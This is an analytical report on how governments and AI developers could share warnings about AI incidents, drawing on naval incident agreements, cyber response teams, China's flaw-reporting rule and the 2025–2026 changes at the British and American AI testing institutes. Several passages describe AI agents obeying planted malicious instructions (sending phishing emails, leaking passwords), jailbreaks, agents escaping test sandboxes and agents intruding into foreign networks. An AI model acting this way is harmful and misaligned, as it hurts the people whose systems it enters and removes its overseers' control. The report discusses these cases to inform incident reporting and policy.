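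Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States sends 100 surveillance flights a year off China's coast and each has a one in 1,000 chance of a collision, or one collision every ten years on average. If new rules halve the risk per flight and the United States responds by doubling its flights, the average stays the same, but China faces twice as many surveillance flights.

The history of INCSEA gives this objection some support. The Americans rejected fixed distances in 1971 partly because such limits would have made intelligence gathering harder. The Soviet Navy could accept this because it also followed American fleets around the world. China gains less from such an arrangement when most encounters happen near its own coast. But American surveillance flights near China began long before the 2014 rules and have many other causes, so it would be difficult to show that the rules increased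 them.

Pedrozo opposed a Chinese version of INCSEA for different reasons. He thought it would give China's navy the prestige of an equal, as the 1972 agreement had done for the Soviet Navy. He also pointed out that it would not cover the vessels responsible for most of the harassment. When Chinese ships obstructed the American surveillance ship USNS Impeccable in 2009, two cargo ships directed by government vessels made the most dangerous moves.

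China's objection could also apply to AI. If a polite notice is enough to settle an intrusion by a runaway agent, companies may worry less about testing agents with access to the live internet. A country that suffered more intrusions than it caused might then see the incident channel as a way to excuse its rival's carelessness.

### What an AI incident channel would lack

Naval officers could usually see what the other side was doing. An AI agent inside a foreign network is more like a submerged submarine, because the victim may not notice it for weeks and sees only part of what it does. The navies' agreement left out submarines, so its success with surface ships is weak evidence that rules for AI agents would work.

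The danger is also less evenly shared in AI incidents than at sea, where both captains could lose their ships in a collision. When an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal, Australian officials had to deal with the intrusion while OpenAI's own systems kept working. A company risks its reputation and customers, but that is a weaker reason to be careful than a captain's risk of dying.

Navies can also order their captains to follow a rule. Neither Beijing nor Washington commands its AI companies in this way, although Beijing has more control over its own. An AI agreement that bound only government agencies would leave out these companies, like a naval agreement that left out the cargo ships around the Impeccable. The domestic reporting rules that Triolo wants would help close this gap.

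Professional contact is easier to reproduce because people who test AI models share methods and a technical vocabulary, much as sailors share signals and customs. Evaluators from several countries have already worked through failed tests together, though American and Chinese evaluators have less of this experience with each other. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Regular meetings about minor intrusions by AI agents could build that habit, as reviews of near collisions did for the navies.

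Meetings between rival governments about AI incidents would probably work best in private. A Soviet admiral could admit a pilot's mistake because newspapers would not report it. AI companies often have to tell customers and the public about a break-in, so the governments could not keep every incident secret, but they could still discuss causes and mistakes privately after the basic facts were public.

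The greatest weakness may be that governments can suspend meetings over political disputes. The meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement, which Godek and Elmgren use as a model for an AI dialogue, stopped for 20 months over a visit to Taiwan. The AI channel currently has even less protection because it has no formal agreement. The two governments could promise in writing to hold technical meetings even during a dispute. Either could break that promise, but with it, officials who wanted to keep talking could use the argument that the Pentagon's lawyer made in 1980.

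## Incident sharing between national cyber response teams

Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) already do for ordinary cyberattacks much of what an incident channel would do for AI. A CERT handles cyber incidents for a country or an organization and regularly warns its counterparts abroad about hacked servers, malicious software and newly discovered flaws. These warnings can help attackers as well as defenders, and political disputes can cut the teams off from each other.

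### How two teams exchange a warning

Suppose a hospital's technicians notice that one of their computers is sending data to an unfamiliar server abroad. They tell their national computer emergency response team (CERT), which searches its records and finds two other organizations whose computers have contacted the same server. The CERT then writes to its counterpart in the country where the server is, usually by encrypted email.

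The message gives the server's internet address, the times of the connections and a digital fingerprint of the malicious file. Security staff call these details indicators of compromise. The foreign team passes them to the company that owns the server, which may find that a criminal has broken in and is using it to hide. The company can then disconnect the server and save its logs. If the logs show other victims, the foreign team can warn their countries too.

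The hospital's CERT sends no patient data and probably doesn't name the hospital. If an intelligence agency supplied the first tip, the CERT also leaves that out, because a rival could use it to work out how the country detects intrusions. The foreign team can still act, since it mainly needs to know which machine to examine.

The sender also marks the message with a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, which tells recipients how far they may pass it on. FIRST, a worldwide association of response teams, maintains the protocol:

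- Red: only the people who received the message may see it.
- Amber: they may share it within their organization and with clients who need it. A stricter version excludes the clients.
- Green: they may share it with others in their professional community, but not publicly.
- Clear: anyone may share it.

These labels rely on trust, because a team that ignores one risks little more than missing the next warning. If a government demands the information, its team may also have to hand it over.

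In 2015, UN member states agreed on 11 voluntary norms for behavior in cyberspace, according to interface's *The New United Nations Mechanism on Cybersecurity*. Under one of them, a state should not harm another country's authorized response teams or use its own for malicious activity abroad. If response teams took part in attacks, other countries would have a reason to hack them and to distrust the files they sent.

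The teams' successes seldom become public, partly because victims prefer to keep them private. One exception was in 2007, when attackers flooded Estonian government and bank websites with traffic. Response teams in Finland, Germany and other friendly countries helped Estonia's team trace and block the traffic. Russia refused Estonia's request for help with the criminal investigation.

### Arrangements between governments

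The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which includes the United States and Russia but not China, adopted its first 11 cyber confidence-building measures in December 2013. According to the text on the Cyber Policy Portal, members would voluntarily share their views on threats and consult each other to reduce the risk of misperception. Their experts would meet at least three times a year. The organization later added five more measures, including one on reporting software flaws (OSCE, 2016). Governments are supposed to exchange such reports through protected channels, according to the text quoted by HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programs. But each government decides how much to provide, so it can follow the measures while revealing almost nothing.

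In June 2013, the United States and Russia agreed on three levels of contact over cyber incidents, according to the White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*. At the lowest level, their CERTs would regularly exchange indicators of attacks that seemed to come from each other's territory. The governments would send formal questions about a serious incident through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which already handled arms-control messages and were staffed at all hours. In a crisis, the White House cybersecurity coordinator could speak over a secure line to the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

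The best-documented use of the arrangement came shortly before the American election of November 2016, after the US government had publicly accused Russia of interfering. On 31 October the Americans sent a message through the risk reduction centers. NBC News quoted one line: "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace."

The Senate Intelligence Committee later counted eight messages in the exchange, four from each side, but only three had any substance. The first American message referred to the earlier accusation and the scanning of state election systems, and the Americans then sent technical data. Moscow denied any connection with the activity and claimed that Russia had also been a victim of some of it.

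The line worked in that messages went both ways and included technical evidence. Susan Rice, the national security adviser, also saw a diplomatic use for it, because Russian officials had often complained that Washington was not using official channels. But the two governments had set up the line to clear up misunderstandings, and the Americans did not think this was one; they wanted to deter Russia. According to *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016), a senior intelligence official told NBC that the message was "muddled" even as a warning, because it set no clear limit and did not state the consequences of crossing it.

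It is unclear how much anyone had used the arrangement before. Journalists reported that the Obama administration had never used the cyber line. This could mean merely that the president had sent no message through it, or it could mean that the two countries had exchanged no information about suspicious intrusions in more than three years.

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2015, the United States and China agreed to answer each other's requests for information and help with malicious cyber activity. They set up a ministerial dialogue, with a hotline for problems over those requests. They also promised not to hack for trade secrets that would benefit their own companies. Officials held three rounds of the dialogue by the end of 2016, but the first Trump administration replaced it with another, which soon lapsed. Little is public about how the two governments used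 the hotline.

The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that successful intrusions by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen sharply, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Xi's reorganization of the military and American criminal charges against Chinese officers may have contributed. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

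### The UN's contact list

UN experts recommended a directory of national contacts in 2013 and 2015, according to *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The directory opened in May 2024. Each country can name a diplomatic and a technical contact, so that officials who discover a serious incident know whom to call. Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024) reported 92 member states on 9 May, and UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* reports that membership later passed 120.

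The UN planned its first "ping" test for June 2024 and a simulated incident for early 2025. In a ping test, the organizers send each contact a message and measure how long the answer takes. Most states took part in the first one, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states*. Ping tests are useful because contact details go out of date, as UNIDIR (2023) warned. But the tests can't show whether an official would be allowed to reply during a real dispute, which was the problem in the 2023 balloon episode.

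By 2026, governments were discussing how to improve the directory. According to a UN transcript, Vanuatu raised concerns at a meeting that year about coherence between the growing number of channels, which include the directory, a separate round-the-clock network for cybercrime and direct contact between CERTs. In a small country, the same few people may have to answer all of them. Russia called for improvements to the directory, legally binding agreements on information security and UN-run cyber exercises for developing countries, according to the Russian association NAIIS's *Substantive Work of the UN Global Mechanism Has Commenced* (2026). Evidence that the directory has calmed a real crisis is hard to find, but it has given more than 120 countries a contact to call, which many may not have had before.

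### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report software flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. The rule was still in force in 2026, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide. Manufacturers often need weeks to repair a flaw, so the ministry usually learns of it while customers are still exposed. The rule also bars researchers from publishing code that shows how to exploit a flaw and, generally, details of the flaw before a repair is available.

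A government could want this information early for good defensive reasons, such as warning power companies to disconnect a vulnerable machine. But Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found in *Sleight of hand* that the ministry has to share the reports with the police ministry and with China's national response team, CNCERT/CC. The response team distributes flaw data through its own database to organizations that are supposed to build it into security products. These organizations include a company that has worked for the Chinese military and a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

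In an interview with The World (2024), Dakota Cary compared the arrangement to the United States ordering every company to report flaws to CISA, a civilian agency, and then having the CIA and NSA work with CISA on the database.

This is good evidence that Chinese intelligence officers can see the reports, but the evidence of what they do with them is weaker. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more flaws unknown to the manufacturer, and thought the rule was a likely reason. Cary and Del Rosso point out that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was more definite, stating in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that the intelligence ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government. Neither the timing of the increase nor the existence of a route for reports to reach the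 ministry proves that a particular report led to a particular attack, and an intelligence service would try hard to hide such a connection.

Intelligence agencies in other countries also collect software flaws, and China's agencies had another source before the 2021 rule. Cary and Del Rosso found that 151 Chinese security companies give at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical, to a separate database run by Chinese intelligence. The 2021 rule added flaws that companies discover in their own products or buy from outside researchers. The government had previously received these only if someone volunteered them.

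The Log4j case suggests how the rule could affect international cooperation. Log4j is free software used in millions of devices. On 24 November 2021, a researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba privately told the American foundation that maintains it about a severe flaw. This was good practice and gave the foundation time to prepare a fix. A month later, the Chinese ministry suspended Alibaba's cloud business from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because Alibaba had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. *Dragon Tails* (Scott, Bracket and colleagues, 2022) notes that the ministry may have acted under the partnership contract rather than the new rule.

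Researchers who feared such penalties might stop reporting flaws to foreign companies. Scott and colleagues looked for this effect in records of flaws reported to Microsoft, Red Hat and open-source projects. They found that national rules can reduce reporting, but less, and less consistently, than they might have expected. According to Cary and Del Rosso's summary of the same study, reports from certain foreign companies also fell significantly after the United States put those companies on a trade blacklist.

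### Microsoft's early warnings

Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft tells security companies about flaws in its products shortly before releasing fixes, so that they can protect their customers sooner. Until 2025, members often received "proof of concept" code, which carries out a harmless version of the attack. Defenders can use this code to check that a new filter works, but attackers can adapt it.

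In July 2025, hackers broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. The victims included the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed at least some of the attacks on hackers backed by the Chinese government, which denied involvement.

Suspicion fell on MAPP because of the dates. Microsoft had told members about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Reuters' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*, and first saw attempts to exploit them on 7 July. ProPublica reported that Microsoft released a repair the next day, but that hackers got around it. Because the first attempts came before the repair, those attackers hadn't learned of the flaws by studying it. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports software flaws,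 called a leak by a MAPP member the "likeliest scenario" in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*.

He may be right, but others knew about the problem before MAPP's members did. In May, a researcher had demonstrated a SharePoint attack at a hacking contest that Childs's organization ran in Berlin. Hackers could also have found the flaws themselves. Microsoft spoke of "multiple working theories on the cause" and did not publish the results of its inquiry, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025).

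Microsoft had linked members of the program to leaks before. Its *MAPP Update* (2012) reported that an investigation had found a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, responsible for disclosing confidential data. In 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking information about flaws in its email software, which Chinese hackers then used in a global campaign. Microsoft reached a finding only in the 2012 case, and those of 2021 and 2025 remain suspicions. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) reports that 12 of 19 companies in MAPP appeared on public lists of Chinese "technical support units". Such ties give a company a reason to pass on what it knows, but they are not evidence that any company did so.

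Microsoft changed the rules without waiting for proof. Members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government no longer get proof-of-concept code. Instead, they get a general written description when Microsoft releases the fix. This seems reasonable, since a Chinese member could break Microsoft's confidentiality rules by obeying Chinese law. But it also delays protection for customers of honest Chinese security companies.

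Adding members to such a program makes leaks more likely, even if the members are mostly trustworthy. If each of 12 members has an independent 1% chance of leaking a given warning, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 11%. With 100 members, it is about 63%.

### The suspension of Russian teams

In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FIRST suspended all its member teams from Russia and Belarus. FIRST cannot stop two teams from emailing each other, but its members meet at conferences, use its mailing lists and vouch for newcomers. A technician who receives an alarming message is more likely to act on it if she has met the sender.

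FIRST had also suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export restrictions. The association describes itself as a technical community, yet it must obey the laws of the countries where it operates. Many members would also have found it hard to share sensitive warnings with teams linked to the Russian state while Russia was attacking Ukrainian networks.

The suspension applied to every Russian team, whatever its conduct. It probably did more harm to routine warnings about criminals than to crisis communication between governments, which have other ways to reach each other. A government that wants AI testers to keep talking through a crisis should therefore check in advance whether sanctions would make their meetings or shared software illegal, and write an exemption if they would.

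### Sharing reports about AI incidents

An AI incident report, like a warning about SharePoint, can describe a flaw that attackers could exploit. Suppose an agent escapes from a test through a flaw in software that many laboratories use to isolate their models. The other laboratories need to know about the flaw, but until they fix it, an attacker who read the report could use it to break into their systems. The sender could leave the escape out of its first notice and describe it after the laboratories have fixed the flaw, much as Microsoft now holds back details from some MAPP members.

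How long to wait depends on how the developer distributes its model. A company that runs the model on its own servers may be able to block a reported jailbreak for every customer within hours. Nobody can do this for downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so the jailbreak may keep working on them for years.

The indicators that CERTs exchange may also be less useful in AI incidents. A file's digital fingerprint helps the next victim only if the attacker uses the same file again, and an AI agent can write new code for every target. The agent's accounts and servers are better clues, but often only the developer can connect them to a particular model and show what instructions it had, so a national CERT depends on the developer for the most important facts.

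Several current schemes are meant to get this information from the companies. Under a California law in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers are expected to send a first report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days after a serious cybersecurity breach. The European deadlines suit an international channel better, since even the ten days OpenAI took in the Hugging Face incident would be too long for a frightened government to wait.

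The California law also covers loss of control over a model mainly when that loss causes death or injury, so it has the same weakness as any rule that applies only after serious harm.

Companies in the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 proposed a center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where American organizations would share information about AI security threats. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a common format for describing AI incidents the same year. China does not belong to the OECD but could adopt the format without joining, and American and Chinese officials would then at least be describing incidents in the same way.

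None of these schemes connects American laboratories directly with Chinese ones. Godek and Elmgren's proposal comes closest, because it would bring company representatives into the governments' dialogue. Direct contact between laboratories would be faster but less private than it looked. If an American company warned a Chinese one about a flaw in software they both used, the Chinese company would probably have to report it to the ministry within two days.

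## How treating AI as a security matter changes cooperation

In 2025 the main British, American and international bodies for testing AI dropped the word "safety" from their names. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreigners' access to two of the most advanced American models, and by September it was asking companies to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had examined them. People who worry about securitization would expect this, because they think governments that see AI as a threat will share less of it. But in September the US and China also agreed to warn each other about AI incidents.

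### How an issue becomes a security issue

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Securitization starts when somebody, usually a political leader, claims that an issue threatens the survival of something valuable, such as a state or a way of life. They call this a securitizing move. It succeeds only if the relevant audience, which might be voters, a parliament or other officials, accepts the claim and will therefore tolerate exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers. An issue can count as securitized even if the government never uses those measures.

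Securitization theory applies whether or not the threat is real. A government could securitize an AI model that is extremely dangerous. Buzan and his coauthors generally preferred ordinary politics, in which people can question a policy and see the reasons for it, but accepted that emergency treatment is sometimes unavoidable.

By this standard, renaming an institute is at most a securitizing move, while an order that overrides normal commercial access to a model is much closer to an exceptional measure.

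### Why it might harm cooperation

The argument that securitization undermines cooperation has three premises about what happens once governments regard a subject as a security matter. First, officials classify more information, so foreign scientists see less of it. Second, governments work only with countries they trust, and perhaps not with all of those. Third, they start to care about how much they gain compared with a rival (relative gains).

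Joseph Grieco, a political scientist, expressed the last idea as a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988):

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

In Grieco's model, a state values cooperation at its own gain minus *k* times the amount by which its partner gains more, where *k* is how much the state minds that gap. Suppose a joint test is worth 5 points to the United States and 7 to China. If *k* is 1, the United States still values the test at 3 points. If *k* is 3, the value falls to −1 and the United States refuses, although the test would have helped both countries. The value reaches zero when *k* is 2.5. Grieco expected *k* to be higher in security matters than in economic ones, and lower between allies than between rivals.

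The argument could fail when both countries gain equally. If each gains 5 points, the gap in the formula is zero and the test is worth 5 to each of them, however high *k* is. Preventing an accidental war might benefit both sides equally in this way. Treating AI as a security matter could even make such a project look more valuable, as security concerns did when the United States shared the designs of its early nuclear locks with the Soviet Union.

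### A new name in London

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, China had signed a declaration on AI that Britain and the United States declined to sign. The British government complained that the text did not deal adequately with national security.

Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would gain a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and would work with the defense ministry's science laboratory. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

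Hogarth's view has some support, because UK AISI was already studying cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons under its old name, and had agreed in 2024 to test models jointly with the United States. Its early staff included researchers from universities and AI companies, and it reported hiring 23 more in the months before February 2024. When it was renamed, the institute added a team and formed closer links with defense and intelligence specialists, but it did not replace these researchers with military or intelligence staff.

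The institute also kept studying problems that have little to do with hostile states. Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025). In May and June 2026, UK AISI published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, and a benchmark based on how users question an AI about its identity.

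The institute also kept publishing. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covered two years of tests, came out ten months after the change of name. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* describes the report's findings on cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, safeguards and early signs of autonomy. For example, the time the institute's experts needed to find a jailbreak that worked on almost any request had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Publishing such findings suggests that the institute had not become mainly secretive.

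The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticized the defense partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security uses of AI, which carry their own risks. An institute that advises the armed forces on using AI may also find it harder to persuade a foreign government that it wants a model's test results only for safety.

### A new job in Washington

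The American change was larger. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would be the AI industry's main government contact for testing and joint research, and would stay within NIST, the standards agency (NIST, 2025). In a statement quoted by CIO Dive, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and he did not present the change as a turn towards security.

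CAISI's mandate combined lighter treatment of American companies with more suspicion of foreign ones. Like its predecessor, it was to evaluate risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It was also to compare American AI with that of adversaries, look for hidden access and malign influence in foreign models, and resist foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome for American companies.

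Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation saw the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He was largely right about domestic testing, since the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) kept making voluntary agreements with companies. The comparison with adversaries was a bigger departure because it gave the body that might one day test models with China an official role in judging who was ahead.

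The international network changed its name last, at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. It kept the same ten members, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name refers to measurement, evaluation and science but not security, so this change is hard to call securitization. A name that sounds purely technical may have made it easier for an American administration that disliked the word "safety" to stay in the network.

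### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI published its first large evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found that DeepSeek's were weaker, particularly at cyber tasks and software engineering.

In its security tests, CAISI gave simulated agents ordinary work and planted malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models. Some sent phishing emails or gave away passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

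These results are worth taking seriously, whatever the motives behind the study. DeepSeek's own researchers had acknowledged in *Nature* earlier that month that attackers could jailbreak its R1 model into giving dangerous answers. A Chinese bank that wanted to use R1 would have as much reason to know about these weaknesses as an American one.

But CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading claims favored by the Chinese Communist Party, and Lutnick presented the whole evaluation as proof that American AI was dominant and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A finding about planted instructions could help DeepSeek's engineers fix their model, but publishing it alongside a political ranking gave Chinese officials an easy reason to dismiss the entire evaluation as propaganda.

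A direct official Chinese reply to the evaluation is hard to find. China's foreign ministry had answered similar concerns in February 2025, when Australia and other countries banned DeepSeek from government devices. It denied that Beijing makes companies collect data illegally, and accused other governments of stretching national security to cover trade and technology. The accusation is too broad, because a government can reasonably keep foreign software off its own devices, but it is stronger when officials who warn about a Chinese product also advertise American ones.

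CAISI's evaluation is good evidence that concern about relative gains now influences American testing. It is weaker evidence of secrecy, since CAISI published its methods and many detailed results. The British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 focused on cyberattacks and is probably a better model for evaluating a rival's AI without insulting the rival.

### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Anthropic had released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and given Mythos, which has fewer, only to selected organizations. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company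 could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known time the United States has used export controls on a specific frontier model for national security reasons. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), foreigners could have regained access only under a license from the department.

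The government's letter to Anthropic did not explain the threat in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which essentially meant asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned the government that the models were vulnerable, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Officials may have known more than they told Anthropic, but outsiders could not judge whether the danger justified the order.

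The order resembles securitization in its speed and secrecy, though the government used existing law. The audience for the government's security claim was less convinced. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It did not accept the security claim, but obeyed the order because it was legally binding.

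The restrictions did not last long. Late in June the government let about 100 American organizations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick said his department had worked closely with Anthropic to analyze and approve Fable (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Fable became publicly available again on 1 July, but Mythos was at first restored only to vetted American organizations.

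### Whether allied testers lost access

UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. The June order, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for allied governments, so British testers would have needed a license to continue. It is unclear whether they got one or were cut off for the full period. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister stressed the institute's earlier access in the House of Lords on 16 June and said the models were unavailable worldwide. She did not say whether the institute could still use them.

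Any interruption was short. By 25 July UK AISI was running Mythos 5 in the cyber test whose agents attacked real people and organizations.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting UK AISI test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this had never happened with an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic said no organization outside the United States had access.

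Politico then reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give new models to UK AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

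This is a serious reason, because if a new model can find flaws in American power stations, a government will want to repair them before more people get the model. But making those repairs doesn't require keeping the model from a small group of British testers who already work with American officials, unless Washington fears that the testers will leak it or be hacked. The same official also said "they're American companies", which sounds more like a claim of ownership than an assessment of risk.

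The loss was partial, because UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. The White House reversed its position after Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, lobbied against it, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. In October Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

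These cases show that partners can lose access even if none of them leaves the network. UK AISI had no legal right to test the models. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that in July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, had called for a regulator that could compel companies to provide access. A British law would help if a company were reluctant, but if Washington had forbidden the company to comply, it could not obey both governments.

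Restricting access may also encourage allies to become less dependent. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) compares AI with satellite navigation. Europe built its own system, Galileo, partly because the United States could deny it GPS, and China built BeiDou. Training a leading model may be beyond most countries, so the white paper behind this comparison recommends running models locally and negotiating access between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. The white paper had not been peer reviewed.

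### The case for calling AI a security matter

Supporters of the security framing argue that it gets governments to act, because ministers are more likely to read a report about attacks on the power grid than one about algorithmic bias. UK AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham promoted its work at the United Nations in September 2026. An ordinary standards laboratory would have been unlikely to get either that position or that attention.

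Funding is less convincing evidence of the security label's effect. Business Standard describes UK AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, but the British government promised £100 million to the taskforce that became the institute in 2023, almost two years before "security" was added to the name. The new name therefore did not bring in that money, though fear of dangerous AI probably helped to secure it.

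A better argument for treating AI as a security matter is that it gives testers access to classified expertise. A university laboratory can test whether a model solves hacking puzzles, but it may not know which flaws hostile states are using. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre knows this, and it worked with UK AISI to advise companies on preparing for more capable models. The American institute had already brought in defense and intelligence experts in 2024, when it still had "safety" in its name. These experts make the tests more realistic, but their involvement makes the results harder to share with China, and sometimes with allies.

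The security framing did not prevent the United States and China from agreeing to set up an AI incident channel. They agreed 17 days after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying models without permission. American limits on foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Both leaders could see AI as a contest and still want a way to find out whether a cyberattack was an accident.

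In Grieco's terms, incident notices suit rivals because both sides gain from avoiding a war and neither has to hand over much technology. Joint testing is harder because one side may learn more than the other. The September agreement fits this pattern, since it covers an incident channel but no joint tests.

### How China sees it

In Chinese, the word *anquan* covers both safety and security. A Chinese official reading about Britain's new AI Security Institute might therefore notice little change in the name and pay more attention to the institute's work with the defense ministry.

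China's official complaint is about exclusion. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, opposed forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' development of AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organization for cooperation. The testing network gives the complaint some basis, because China has never belonged to it. But the events of 2025 did not cause its exclusion, which began while the network still had "safety" in its name.

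Chinese leaders also treat AI as a security matter. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI risks. China's 48-hour rule on reporting software flaws is another security measure, and it makes foreign partners more cautious. Beijing's objection to other governments stretching the idea of national security would be more persuasive if Beijing interpreted the idea narrowly at home.

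Jinghan Zeng, a scholar of Chinese politics, argued in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) that the central government framed AI as a security matter largely to mobilize local governments, companies and researchers to develop it. If so, the framing is aimed mostly at a domestic audience, and Chinese warnings about AI do not necessarily mean that Beijing wants to cut itself off from other countries. Zeng also thought the framing could harm China's own AI ambitions, which depended partly on international exchanges.

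### How much the framing caused

The premise about relative gains has the best support of the three, because comparing American models with those of adversaries became part of CAISI's job. The record on secrecy is mixed, since the US government gave little explanation for the June order but both institutes continued to publish detailed results. The premise about losing partners has the least support if it means that fewer countries cooperate, because the network kept all its members and UK AISI signed new agreements with Australia and Germany. It has more support if it means that even close allies can no longer count on seeing the newest models.

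It is harder to show that calling AI a security matter caused these changes. The Trump administration also wanted American companies to dominate the market and disliked international regulation, which Trump called a "globalist scheme". Either could have made it less willing to share. The United States was already absent from the network's second exercise in February 2025, four months before its institute changed its name. By 2026, models had also become much better at breaking into computers, so a government might have restricted them even if it had never called AI a security matter.

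Britain adopted the security name first and most openly, yet it kept publishing, took over coordination of the network and lobbied for more shared testing. It has no leading AI developer to protect, while the United States has several. This suggests that the effect of treating AI as a security matter depends a great deal on whether the country doing so also owns the models that others want to test.
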